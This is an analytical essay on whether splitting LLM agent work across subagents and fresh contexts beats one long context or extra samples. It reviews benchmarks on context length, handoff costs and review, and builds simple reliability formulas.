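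Yan makes an exception for Claude Code. In June 2025 he wrote that its subagents usually answered questions and didn't write code, and that the main agent never worked in parallel with them. He accepted that this kept the investigative work out of the main agent's history and let that agent run for longer. Although he criticized multi-agent systems, he agreed with Anthropic and Willison about the benefit of a separate context for a search. He objected to delegating decisions. Claude Code no longer follows the design he approved of, because its subagents now run in the background by default and some of them can edit files.

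Anthropic accepted part of the objection at the time. It said that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context, or in which agents depend heavily on one another, and that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could truly be done in parallel than research did.

Ten months later Cognition had partly changed its position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that some multi-agent systems now work in practice, as long as only one agent at a time makes changes and the others contribute advice or information. He still sees little adoption of systems in which many agents write code in parallel. Cognition does let a manager agent split a large task among child agents, but this took more work than the company expected, partly because managers acted as if their children shared information that the children didn't have.

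The change is clearest in code review. Cognition has one agent write code and another review it, and the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of changes), about 58% of them severe. Yan says this works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, which is nearly the opposite of his first principle in 2025. He explains that the reviewer has to work out what the code does without the original instructions, so it may question a mistake that the user asked for. He also says it can reason better because its context is shorter.

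The bug counts don't show that the fresh context is responsible, since any second look at the code might find bugs, even one by the agent that wrote it. Yan's comparison with reviewers that share context is the relevant evidence, but he publishes no numbers for it. The agent that wrote the code still needs its history after the review, because it has to decide which reported bugs to fix based on what it knows of the user's wishes.

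Cognition also lets a cheaper model call a more capable one for advice when a problem looks difficult. It found that the cheaper model was bad at choosing which context to pass on, so its working solution is to give the capable model a fork of the entire conversation. A reviewer benefits from having less context because its job is to catch the first agent's unexamined assumptions, but an adviser without the full history may give advice that doesn't fit the problem.

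## Does a fresh context make a model more reliable?

Developers who delegate to protect a context window assume that a fuller window makes the model worse. The text may be too long, or it may contain irrelevant or misleading material. An instruction may be so far back that the model stops following it. The model may also repeat its own earlier mistakes because they are still in the context. In real sessions these problems occur together. After an hour on the settings bug, an agent may have a long context, two outdated copies of the save routine, a formatting rule from the start of the session and a wrong theory it wrote itself. The problems are worth separating because a fresh context isn't the best remedy for all of them.

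### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts at the beginning and the question at the end. They also asked the models to recite the problems word for word, to check that the models could still find the facts. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

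Essays used as filler can distract a model, so Du and colleagues tried blank spaces instead, and then masked the filler completely. With masking, the model could attend only to the facts and the question, as in the short version, but the two were still separated by the length of the filler. With a separation of 30,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy on grade-school math still fell from 86.1% to 66.5%. On a task that only required adding three numbers from a list of fifty, it fell from 97% to 47%. Mistral-7B, another small open model, lost between 7.9 and 34 percentage points on the four tasks.

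This is good evidence that length alone can hurt performance, at least in small models from 2024. Du and colleagues relate the drop to a positional bias that models acquire in training. If they are right, better training on long texts should reduce it. The larger commercial models they tested with blank spaces were already less affected. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task and 7 points on math, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on math. The paper also reports a drop of 67.6 points for Claude on multiple-choice questions, but its Claude results for two other tasks are identical to each other at every length, so I would set the Claude figures aside.

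Du and colleagues then tried a remedy that closely resembles delegation. The model first recites the relevant facts from the long text, then answers the question in a fresh context containing only the question and those facts. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's math accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points from the same method on a test with long documents. The method also depends on the model finding the right facts, which is harder in a real codebase than in a text where they are always at the top.

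### Irrelevant and misleading material

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025), a report from the AI search company Chroma, tested 18 models on simple tasks while varying the input length. The most realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. The models received the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, in one condition and only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, in the other. All the models did much better with the short version. Letting a model think before answering helped in both conditions but didn't close the gap.

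The models failed in different ways. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't contain the dates, although it did. Claude models often declined to answer when unsure, which accounts for much of their drop in performance on the long version. In a separate test with misleading passages, GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer.

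In that separate test, models had to find the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. Hong and colleagues hid the answer in a long text, along with near misses such as advice from a college professor or a high school classmate. One near miss lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the damage grew with the length of the text. Near misses seem closer to a coding agent's situation than blank spaces are, since its context is full of them, such as the function that saves a different window's settings.

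A 300-token extract is also a very favorable version of a fresh context, because Hong and colleagues made the extracts from a dataset in which the relevant passages were already labelled. A parent agent has no such labels when it writes a brief. It has to pick out the relevant parts of its history while still reading the long context that is thought to make it less reliable. The gap between the two conditions is therefore better read as the most that a good brief could recover.

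### An instruction 63,000 tokens back

Anchan and Sen ran a pilot on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, that shows how much the results depend on the definition of failure. They generated 100 arithmetic word problems with six operations each and sampled two answers to each problem at each of five context loads, for 200 calls per load. The context began with an instruction to finish with a line containing "ANSWER:" and the number. This was followed by prose without any digits, presented as material from earlier in the session, and then the problem.

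| Context load (tokens) | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

The model's arithmetic accuracy at 63,000 tokens was within about four points of its accuracy at 107 tokens. But at the highest load it left out the answer line in 51 of 200 responses, 47 of which still had the right number. A program looking for the answer line would have rejected more than a quarter of the responses, although a person reading them would have seen no decline. Anchan and Sen got a third curve from a grader that took the last whole number in each response as the answer, because it sometimes wrongly picked up a remainder.

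The claim that "the model degrades at 60,000 tokens" doesn't mean much without a definition of failure. For agents, the stricter definition is often the right one, because a harness can't run a tool call in the wrong format, and a correct repair may be unacceptable if the agent ignored an instruction to leave a certain file alone.

The flat arithmetic curve seems to conflict with the results on Llama and Mistral. The position of the problem may be part of the explanation. Anchan and Sen put the whole problem after the filler, so the model never had to connect a question with facts thousands of tokens earlier. But position can't explain all of the difference, because Du and colleagues still saw drops of up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when they placed the facts right next to the question. The models also differ, and gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers. The pilot used irrelevant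 filler, and the same model got much worse with length on a ledger task in which each step depended on earlier ones, so the flat curve doesn't show that gpt-oss-20b is immune to length.

A fresh context puts an old instruction closer to the current question only if the instruction is included in it. An Explore subagent in Claude Code, for example, gets the project's rules only if the parent agent passes them on. Repeating an instruction next to the current question would use less compute than starting a new context. Anchan and Sen expect repetition to remove most of the decline, though they didn't test this in the pilot.

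### Mistakes that invite more mistakes

An agent's context also contains its own earlier outputs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of these outputs with a simple task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

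This separates the effect of mistakes from the effect of length, because the history has the same number of turns however many of its answers are wrong. The scoring also ignores inherited errors, so a turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong.

When every answer in the history was correct, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did them little harm. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training, much of which rewards models for predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a series of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

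Deleting the earlier turns reduced the problem, which supports using a fresh context. Thinking before each answer removed it in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their previous answers. An agent that runs on a reasoning model may therefore gain less from a clean history than the results for other models suggest, at least on tasks where each step doesn't depend on the reasoning in the last one. When debugging, however, an agent needs to remember what it has already tried.

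### Early guesses in a conversation

A single wrong assumption can do lasting damage. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before a boy is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals in later messages how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants and how quickly they melt.

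Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over the conversation than when the model got all of it at the start. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single prompt, performance was 95.1% of its level with the complete instruction, so splitting the instruction hadn't removed much information. The models tended to propose a solution before they had all the facts, then rely on it too much when new facts arrived. The performance of two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, dropped about as much as that of the rest. They wrote longer replies, which left more room for assumptions.

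The most relevant result for context isolation comes from a smaller test on four of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 90.9 with all the pieces in one fresh prompt and 59.1 when they arrived over a conversation. If a final message then restated every piece, its score rose to 76.6. That message contained all the information in the fresh prompt, so the remaining 14-point gap seems to be due to the earlier conversation.

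Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree with this account. They argue that the models haven't lost any capability but misunderstand what the user means. This is persuasive for the early turns, when the model has to guess, but less so for the test with a final restatement, which leaves little to guess. Their explanation could still hold there if the earlier guesses affect how the model reads the restatement, but then a fresh context would help under either explanation.

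Newer models still show the effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the split-instruction test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, Luna scored 0.137 lower and Grok 0.164 lower with the split instruction than with the complete one, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.193 lower.

They then replaced each of the model's earlier replies in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. To check whether the shorter context alone explained the gain, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations where they compared the two versions, the gain was 0.069 with short replacements and 0.068 with long ones, so the harm came from the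 content of the replies rather than their length.

Removing the models' own replies raised scores by only 0.027 overall, around a seventh of the average of about 0.186 that the five models had lost in the split conversations. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software tools but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its earlier replies. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, about half of the conversations that had failed now succeeded, but 14.7% of those that had succeeded now failed. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since repeated runs sometimes gave different results even at temperature 0. Still, the drop on coding tasks suggests that earlier replies often contain work the model needs, which a fresh context discards along with the mistakes.

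### A reviewer who hasn't seen the author's reasoning

The other supposed benefit of a fresh context is independent review. Anthropic and Cognition recommend this kind of review, in which the reviewer sees the finished code but not the discussion behind it.

New evidence can also improve a review, and its effect is easy to confuse with that of a fresh context. Suppose the reviewer opens the application, clicks Save and sees an error. It has learned something the author didn't know, but the author could have clicked Save too. To find out what the fresh context contributes, a researcher would have to give two reviewers the same code, instructions and tools, and include the author's conversation in only one reviewer's context.

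Anchan and Sen give a formula for the possible benefit. Review lowers the failure rate by q(1 − ρ) × e × (1 − f), where e is the probability that the author makes an error, q is the probability that a fully independent reviewer catches it, ρ is the degree to which the reviewer shares the author's blind spots, and f is the probability that a second attempt fails after an error is caught. With invented values of 20% for e and f and 60% for q, a reviewer with ρ = 0.5 removes 4.8 percentage points of failure and one with ρ = 0.2 removes 7.7. A fresh context helps if it lowers ρ. Anchan and Sen call this hypothesis "plausible and not established" and say that a test would need to use the same review prompt on the same work, with and without a fresh context.

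Evidence suggests that models are less likely to correct errors in text they treat as their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to the same error in their own output and in text from someone else. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to correct 41.4%. But a new context may not be necessary to fix this. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the model's output reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests the model could already detect the errors but needed a prompt to look for them.

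A more direct comparison of review sessions gives a weaker result. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song had a model review 30 pieces of work containing 150 known errors, either in the session that produced the work or in a fresh session that contained only the finished work. The fresh sessions did better in the first of three runs, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.008).

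*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-analyses the data after excluding one same-session run of uncertain origin. Fresh-session reviews then score 28.6% on F1, and same-session reviews score 27.1%. F1 combines the share of real errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The p-value is now 0.26, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The fresh reviewer also couldn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. Hiding the request could help, as Cognition believes, but it also keeps the reviewer from noticing when the author has left out part of what was requested.

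Song's clearer finding is that one review in a fresh session did better than two consecutive reviews in the original session, although the wording of the review instructions also differed. In a follow-up experiment, a second round of review made performance worse and increased false alarms by 62%. If a developer is going to run another review, these results favour starting a new session for it, but they don't show that the first review needs one.

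### Whether an extra sample could do the checking

Like a reviewer with a fresh context, an extra sample hasn't seen the first run's reasoning. If a second run on the original bug report names a different faulty file, the disagreement is a warning. The second run also hasn't seen the first run's solution, so in that respect it is more independent than a reviewer, which has to read the solution and may be swayed by it. Both still use the same model as the first run, so both may share its blind spots.

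For short answers, comparing samples is therefore a reasonable substitute for review. It works less well for a code change, where a mismatch doesn't show which version is wrong, or whether either is. A reviewer can point to a line and explain the problem, but the reviewer doesn't have to be a subagent. A developer's script can send the finished code to the model with a fixed request to list any bugs, and repeat this five times if one review seems unreliable. Those five reviews are extra samples on a review prompt. They start in fresh contexts and need no brief from the agent that wrote the code.

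## When does splitting a task across contexts beat one long context?

A fresh context can make a model more reliable, but the work has to reach it through a brief, a note or a returned result, and each of these can leave something out. Splitting a task helps if the gain in reliability is larger than the loss from missing information. The argument against splitting is based on a short proof.

### A message can't add to its source

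Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C the full context of a single agent, and M the messages that agents in a multi-agent system pass to one another. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Because the agents produce M from C, M can lose information about Y but can't gain any:

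I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

The lowest error rate possible with C also can't be higher than the lowest possible with the message M. An agent that has C could write M itself and answer from M alone, exactly as the other agent would.

The proof compares one agent that reads everything with several agents that read parts and exchange summaries. It also covers subagents that find something new, such as the browser agent that sees the error message when it clicks Save, because a single agent could have opened the browser too, and C would then include the whole session.

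The proof's main premise, which Tran and Kiela state, is that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. The inequality applies to the best possible reader of C, but the models in the previous section often did worse with a long text than with a short extract from it. If a model in effect reads a degraded version of C, we can't tell from the inequality whether that version contains more or less about Y than M does. The proof therefore rules out any benefit from splitting for an ideal reader, but not for an actual language model.

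### Equal budgets on multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela compared single agents with multi-agent systems, giving both the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They used two sets of multi-hop questions, which require several linked facts, and tested four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70B DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

In the main multi-agent system, called Sequential, a planner divides the question into ordered steps. A separate worker does each step with an equal share of the budget, after reading the question, the plan and the outputs of earlier steps. An aggregator then writes the final answer. In a second system, workers solve independent subtasks in parallel, much as subagents do. In a third, two debaters answer the question and criticise each other. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and both sets of questions.

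| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, no system had room for useful reasoning. With 1,000, the single agent scored 3.9 points higher than Sequential and 4.9 points higher than parallel subtasks. With 10,000, debate scored nearly as high as the single agent, but the budget was only an upper limit and debate used more of it. On the harder set of questions, Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,462 thinking tokens as a single agent and 4,465 in a debate, and the single agent still scored higher.

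In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a budget of 5,000 scored 47.0% on the harder questions in a debate and 41.9% as a single agent. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, close enough that the remaining difference could be noise.

The Gemini budgets are also less equal than they look, because Tran and Kiela matched the number of thinking tokens they requested and couldn't verify how many the model used. When they requested 10,000 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's interface reported an average of 1,687 for the single agent, and the visible reasoning came to about 359. The results for the two open models don't have this problem.

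The single agent also beat Sequential on all five Gemini models tested without a limit on thinking, but by 0.3 points or less on four of them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest, scored 49.1% as a single agent and 48.9% with Sequential. This suggests that passing messages may lower scores very little when the thinking budget isn't tight.

These experiments are a fair test of short reasoning problems, but they include few of the conditions that lead developers to use subagents. The single agents seldom wrote more than a couple of thousand tokens of reasoning, and Tran and Kiela excluded tools. In contrast, a parent agent with 40,000 tokens of history and three large searches to make may have a context long enough to reduce its accuracy.

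### Corrupted reasoning

If splitting helps because models use context imperfectly, then damaging the single agent's context should eventually favour the multi-agent system. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B and a budget of 1,000 tokens. They let the model write its reasoning, corrupted that text but not the question, and then had the model answer.

Without corruption, the single agent scored 26.0% and Sequential scored 22.9%. When random tokens replaced 70% of the reasoning, the single agent fell to 20.0% and Sequential scored 22.5%. When a mask symbol replaced 70% of the words, the single agent scored 22.0% and Sequential scored 23.1%, a gap that could be noise.

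Sequential's score hardly changed in either test, so the reversal came almost entirely from the single agent's decline. Sequential may be more robust because each worker writes a short output that the next one reads along with the original question. A later worker therefore has a chance to recover from damage to an earlier worker's reasoning.

Other kinds of corruption didn't reverse the result. The single agent still led by 22.9% to 21.5% with 70% of the words deleted, and by 25.6% to 23.3% with 30 irrelevant sentences on similar topics added. Those sentences are more like the clutter in a coding agent's context than random tokens are, but 30 sentences is far less text than an hour of search results. The experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but not how long a real context has to be before it happens.

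### Attention tax and handoff tax

Anchan and Sen try to calculate that point from quantities a developer could measure. Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, handling one transaction per step for L steps. The task statement takes up c₀ tokens, and each transaction adds k more. By step i, a single agent has c₀ + ki tokens in its context.

The chance that a step fails depends on the context load c. Anchan and Sen express it as a log-loss, g(c), which is minus the natural logarithm of the step's chance of success. When failures are rare, the log-loss is close to the chance of failure, so a 2% failure rate gives a log-loss of about 0.02. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so if steps fail independently and the task succeeds only when every step does, the task's log-loss is the sum of its steps' log-losses.

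Suppose a fresh agent handles each transaction and leaves a summary of s tokens for the next one. After the first step, each agent reads only c₀ + s + k tokens, however long the ledger is. But each summary may omit or distort something, which adds a handoff loss, h. To measure h, a researcher would run the same steps from the full history and from the summary, then subtract the part of the difference due to context length.

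In the simplest case, log-loss rises in a straight line with context load, so g(c) = g₀ + λc, where λ is the log-loss that each extra token adds. The attention tax at step i is then the single agent's log-loss minus the fresh agent's, before the handoff tax:

λ(c₀ + ki) − λ(c₀ + s + k) = λ(k(i − 1) − s)

This grows by λk at every step, while the handoff tax stays the same. To find when splitting wins, add up the attention tax from step 2 to step L and subtract L − 1 handoffs. The values of i − 1 from step 2 to step L add up to L(L − 1)/2, so the total advantage of splitting is:

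λkL(L − 1)/2 − λs(L − 1) − h(L − 1) = (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

For any task longer than one step, this is positive when:

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

The crossover is the length at which splitting starts to beat one long context. A long summary delays the crossover because it takes up space in the fresh context and takes tokens to write, though this formula counts only the space. A longer summary may also preserve more information and so reduce h. In the model, the best summary length is the point where one more token would add as much attention tax as it saves in handoff tax.

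For the ledger, Anchan and Sen use plausible rather than measured values of λ = 0.000005, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02. This makes λk 0.002 and λs 0.0015, so the crossover is at 2 × (0.0015 + 0.02) / 0.002 = 21.5. One agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of one-transaction agents does better on longer ones.

### How many steps each agent should take

Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, however. If each agent handles m transactions, the chain pays the handoff tax only once every m steps, or h/m per step. But each agent's context also grows while it works, which adds an average of about λkm/2 per step. The best m makes the sum of these two costs as small as possible. For a long task, that happens when:

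m = √(2h/(λk))

With the ledger's values, this is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5 transactions per agent. The best assignment length grows with the handoff penalty and shrinks when failures rise more steeply.

The table shows the chance of getting a whole ledger right, calculated from the same invented values plus Anchan and Sen's c₀ = 1,000 and g₀ = 0.002.

| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every transaction | New agent every five |
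|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 16% |

The crossover at 22 transactions therefore applies only when each agent handles one transaction. With five transactions per agent, the same formulas give a crossover at eight. A developer who tried single-step agents on a 10-transaction ledger would see splitting do worse than one long context, although giving each agent five transactions would have done slightly better.

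### Why a flat curve favours one agent

If a model is equally reliable at every context length, λ is zero, and a fresh agent does each step no better than the single agent would. Every handoff can only add failures, so splitting never beats one long context, no matter how long the task is or how many steps each agent takes. This matches Tran and Kiela's conclusion for a model that makes perfect use of its context.

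A real curve may also rise and then level off. If it levels off early enough, the attention tax at a single step never exceeds the handoff tax, and agents that take one step each always lose to a single agent. Agents with longer assignments can still win, because each incurs the handoff tax only once and avoids a small attention tax at every step. In one example that Anchan and Sen calculate, one-step agents never beat a single agent, but two-step agents do on every task of 28 steps or more.

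Whether splitting helps also depends on what counts as a failure. In the gpt-oss-20b pilot from the previous section, arithmetic accuracy hardly changed with length, so splitting would not have improved the arithmetic. When a missing answer line also counted as a failure, the best fit was flat up to about 27,000 tokens and rose after that.

With a curve like that, an agent should take as many steps as fit below the point where failures start to rise, because handing off earlier incurs the handoff tax without any benefit. Anchan and Sen estimate that one-step agents would start to do better after 103 steps if each step added 400 tokens, but after only 20 if each added 2,000. Both estimates assume a handoff tax of 0.02. The difference suggests that splitting is more useful for agents that read large files or long search results, which is what developers say they use subagents for.

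### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then ran the ledger task with gpt-oss-20b. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000, and the model has to update the balance after each transaction. Memo text pads the transactions to about 400 tokens each. Some transactions refer to earlier ones. A "release", for example, returns the money from a "hold" three to twelve steps earlier but gives only the hold's ID, so the model has to find the amount in its context or in a note.

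One system handled the whole ledger in a single conversation, while the other started a fresh conversation every five transactions. Before each switch, the outgoing agent wrote a note with the balance, every open hold, and the IDs and amounts of the last twelve transactions. Both systems worked on the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

In the single conversation, the share of steps that failed rose from 2.7% when the context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was above 36,000. The increase was much steeper than in the pilot, where the filler was irrelevant.

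To measure the handoff tax, the researchers ran twelve transactions on a separate set of 100 ledgers, then ran the next five twice, once from the full history and once from a note. Not counting percentage fees, which depend on the balance already being right, 5.2% of the steps failed with the history and 2.0% with the note. But the note's context was much shorter, and once the researchers removed the expected benefit of that, the note did slightly worse than the history. The handoff tax was 0.036, including a small allowance for notes that passed on the wrong balance.

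In these measurements, the crossover was at 10 transactions. In the next table, a ledger counts as successful if the model handled every non-fee transaction correctly and every note carried the balance forward unchanged.

| Transactions | Predicted, one context | Predicted, fresh every five | Observed, one context | Observed, fresh every five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
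| 50 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Fresh contexts won at all three lengths, and chance alone would rarely produce differences this large (p = 0.014 at 20 transactions and 0.001 or less at the others). They also won when only the final balance had to be right, by 0.64 to 0.49, 0.18 to 0.04 and 0.10 to 0.00. Splitting slowed the decline in reliability, but the split system still failed on 89 of the 100 longest ledgers.

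The predictions are close, but only those for the split system are a real test. The first prediction describes the same single-agent runs that produced the failure curve, so a good match there is unsurprising. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs had finished, which made it easier to choose a method that happens to fit.

The handoff tax is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with no tax or with a tax five times the estimate. The estimated crossover is also uncertain, ranging from 6 to 27 transactions. No run used a ledger of about 10 transactions, so the experiment shows which system wins on longer ledgers but doesn't test whether the winner changes at the predicted crossover. It also covers only one small model and one task.

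Anchan and Sen designed the task, so they knew that no transaction would refer back more than twelve steps, and they told the agents to record the last twelve in their notes. Many briefs lack this advantage. An agent that has spent an hour on the settings bug doesn't know which of its findings the next agent will need, so the handoff tax could be much higher.

The split system also generated more tokens on the shortest ledgers, an average of 1,611 against the single conversation's 806, because it had to write notes. It didn't get more reasoning per transaction, though, and by 100 transactions both systems generated about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the single conversation had processed about 2 million input tokens, against 200,000 for the split system, because every call resent its history.

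The single conversation may have got worse because of the earlier mistakes it accumulated as well as its length. Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier mistakes can lead to more mistakes, and Anchan and Sen acknowledge that their curve combines both effects. Separating the effects matters more for explaining the result than for choosing between the two systems, since a fresh context removes both the length and the old answers, apart from what the note repeats.

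### A million steps with complete state

In the model, the handoff tax limits how far a task can be split. Even if every agent does its own step perfectly, the chance of success is at most e^(−(L − 1)h). With a handoff tax of 0.02, a chain of a million one-step agents has practically no chance of success. For the maximum chance to stay above about one in three, the tax would have to be no more than roughly one in a million.

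Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a chain of this length in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose each move.

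Each call received the strategy, the position of every disk and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. It needed no other information about the earlier moves, because the strategy gives the same next move however the disks got there. The message therefore described the state completely. In Tran and Kiela's terms, M contained everything in C that mattered for the next move, so the two sides of their inequality were equal.

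As Meyerson and colleagues lengthened the puzzle by adding disks, short contexts also kept the model's error rate roughly constant. But a constant error rate isn't enough for a million moves, because a single error ruins the solution and a rate of one per thousand would produce about a thousand errors.

The researchers therefore drew several samples for each move and accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, because these were more likely to be wrong. If each sample has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error and the errors are independent, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion moves. The full run had no errors. The result depended on both extra samples and separate contexts, so it isn't evidence that separate contexts alone can make a long task reliable.

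Voting gave Meyerson and colleagues another reason to keep each assignment short. If an agent has to make ten moves, two samples agree only when all ten match, so the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent. This would be true even if the model were just as accurate in a long context.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied a correct strategy and the whole state fits in a few lines. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important practical problems can be divided the same way. For the settings bug, a fresh agent can read the part of the state that is in the code on disk. But the explanations an earlier agent ruled out, and why, may exist only in that agent's conversation.

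### When a complete message isn't enough

Passing on the complete state doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well in a fresh context. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) compared three ways of solving the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap sides along a single row. The model either attempted the whole puzzle in one response, restarted from the current position whenever it stopped, or made each move in a separate context. It had the strategy in every case.

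Separate contexts usually worked best. They even did better than restarts, which also clear the context but only after many moves. This result supports dividing the work into small steps. In Checkers Jumping, though, a few moves caused most of the errors. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to lose count of long rows of identical pieces, and on some moves more than half of its samples were wrong. Voting can't correct these errors, because taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

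With a separate context and a vote for each move, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13. Pushkin and Abbé then let the model look eight moves ahead when its samples disagreed, and combined votes from the current position and the one before it. These changes raised the success rate with 13 pieces to 76% but used more than four times as many tokens.

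Starting fresh can make a model less accurate, and GPT-5.2 shows this most clearly. On its hardest move in a puzzle with 15 pieces of each colour, it was right in half of the samples when it started from the position just before that move, in 74% when it started one move earlier and worked forward, and in all of them when it started two moves earlier. The starting position was complete each time, so the model wasn't missing any information. It seems to have benefited from working through the previous moves itself.

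By Anchan and Sen's definition, this would count as a handoff tax, even though the message left nothing out. The tax also varies from one step to the next, while in their model it is the same for every handoff. On the more complex puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it restarted after several moves than when every move was isolated. So where a developer divides a task may matter as much as how often, because a difficult step can be easier for an agent that has just done the steps leading up to it.

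### Context management and the number of agents

The ledger experiment did not require more than one agent. The conversations ran one after another, with the same model and the same kind of instructions, and no parent agent supervised them. A developer could equally describe the split system as a single agent that resets its context at each handoff, after every five transactions.

In this model, splitting also reduces the log-loss for parallel work. Suppose a task has three independent searches of 20 steps each, with the same λ, k and h as in the ledger example. In one growing context, the 60 steps add about λk × 60²/2 = 3.6 to the log-loss. In three separate contexts, they add about 3 × λk × 20²/2 = 1.2, plus 0.06 for three handoffs. The saving comes from keeping the results of one search out of the context for the next.

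A single agent that ran the searches one at a time, kept a note from each and cleared the rest from its context would have the same log-loss in this calculation. Anchan and Sen therefore attribute the benefit to context management and treat the second agent as incidental. Three subagents could finish sooner by running in parallel, but the model measures only reliability.

The model also leaves out the parent agent, which keeps its history and could send a new brief if a subagent lacked information. A lossy handoff would therefore do less harm to a subagent than to an agent that has cleared its own context, but only if the parent detects that something is missing.

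## Do subagents beat extra samples at equal compute?

Anthropic's figures suggest that a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. At equal compute, it therefore has to beat the best of almost four full attempts by that agent. Many published comparisons give the single agent only one attempt, so they don't test this.

### What a majority of five buys

Suppose a model gets a question wrong with probability 0.2, and a developer takes a majority vote of five samples. The vote fails when at least three samples are wrong. If the samples are independent, the probability of that is:

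10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Five samples therefore cut the failure rate from 20% to 5.8%, and eleven would cut it to 1.2%. The actual failure rate can be lower, because wrong answers often differ from one another and two matching right answers may be enough to win the vote.

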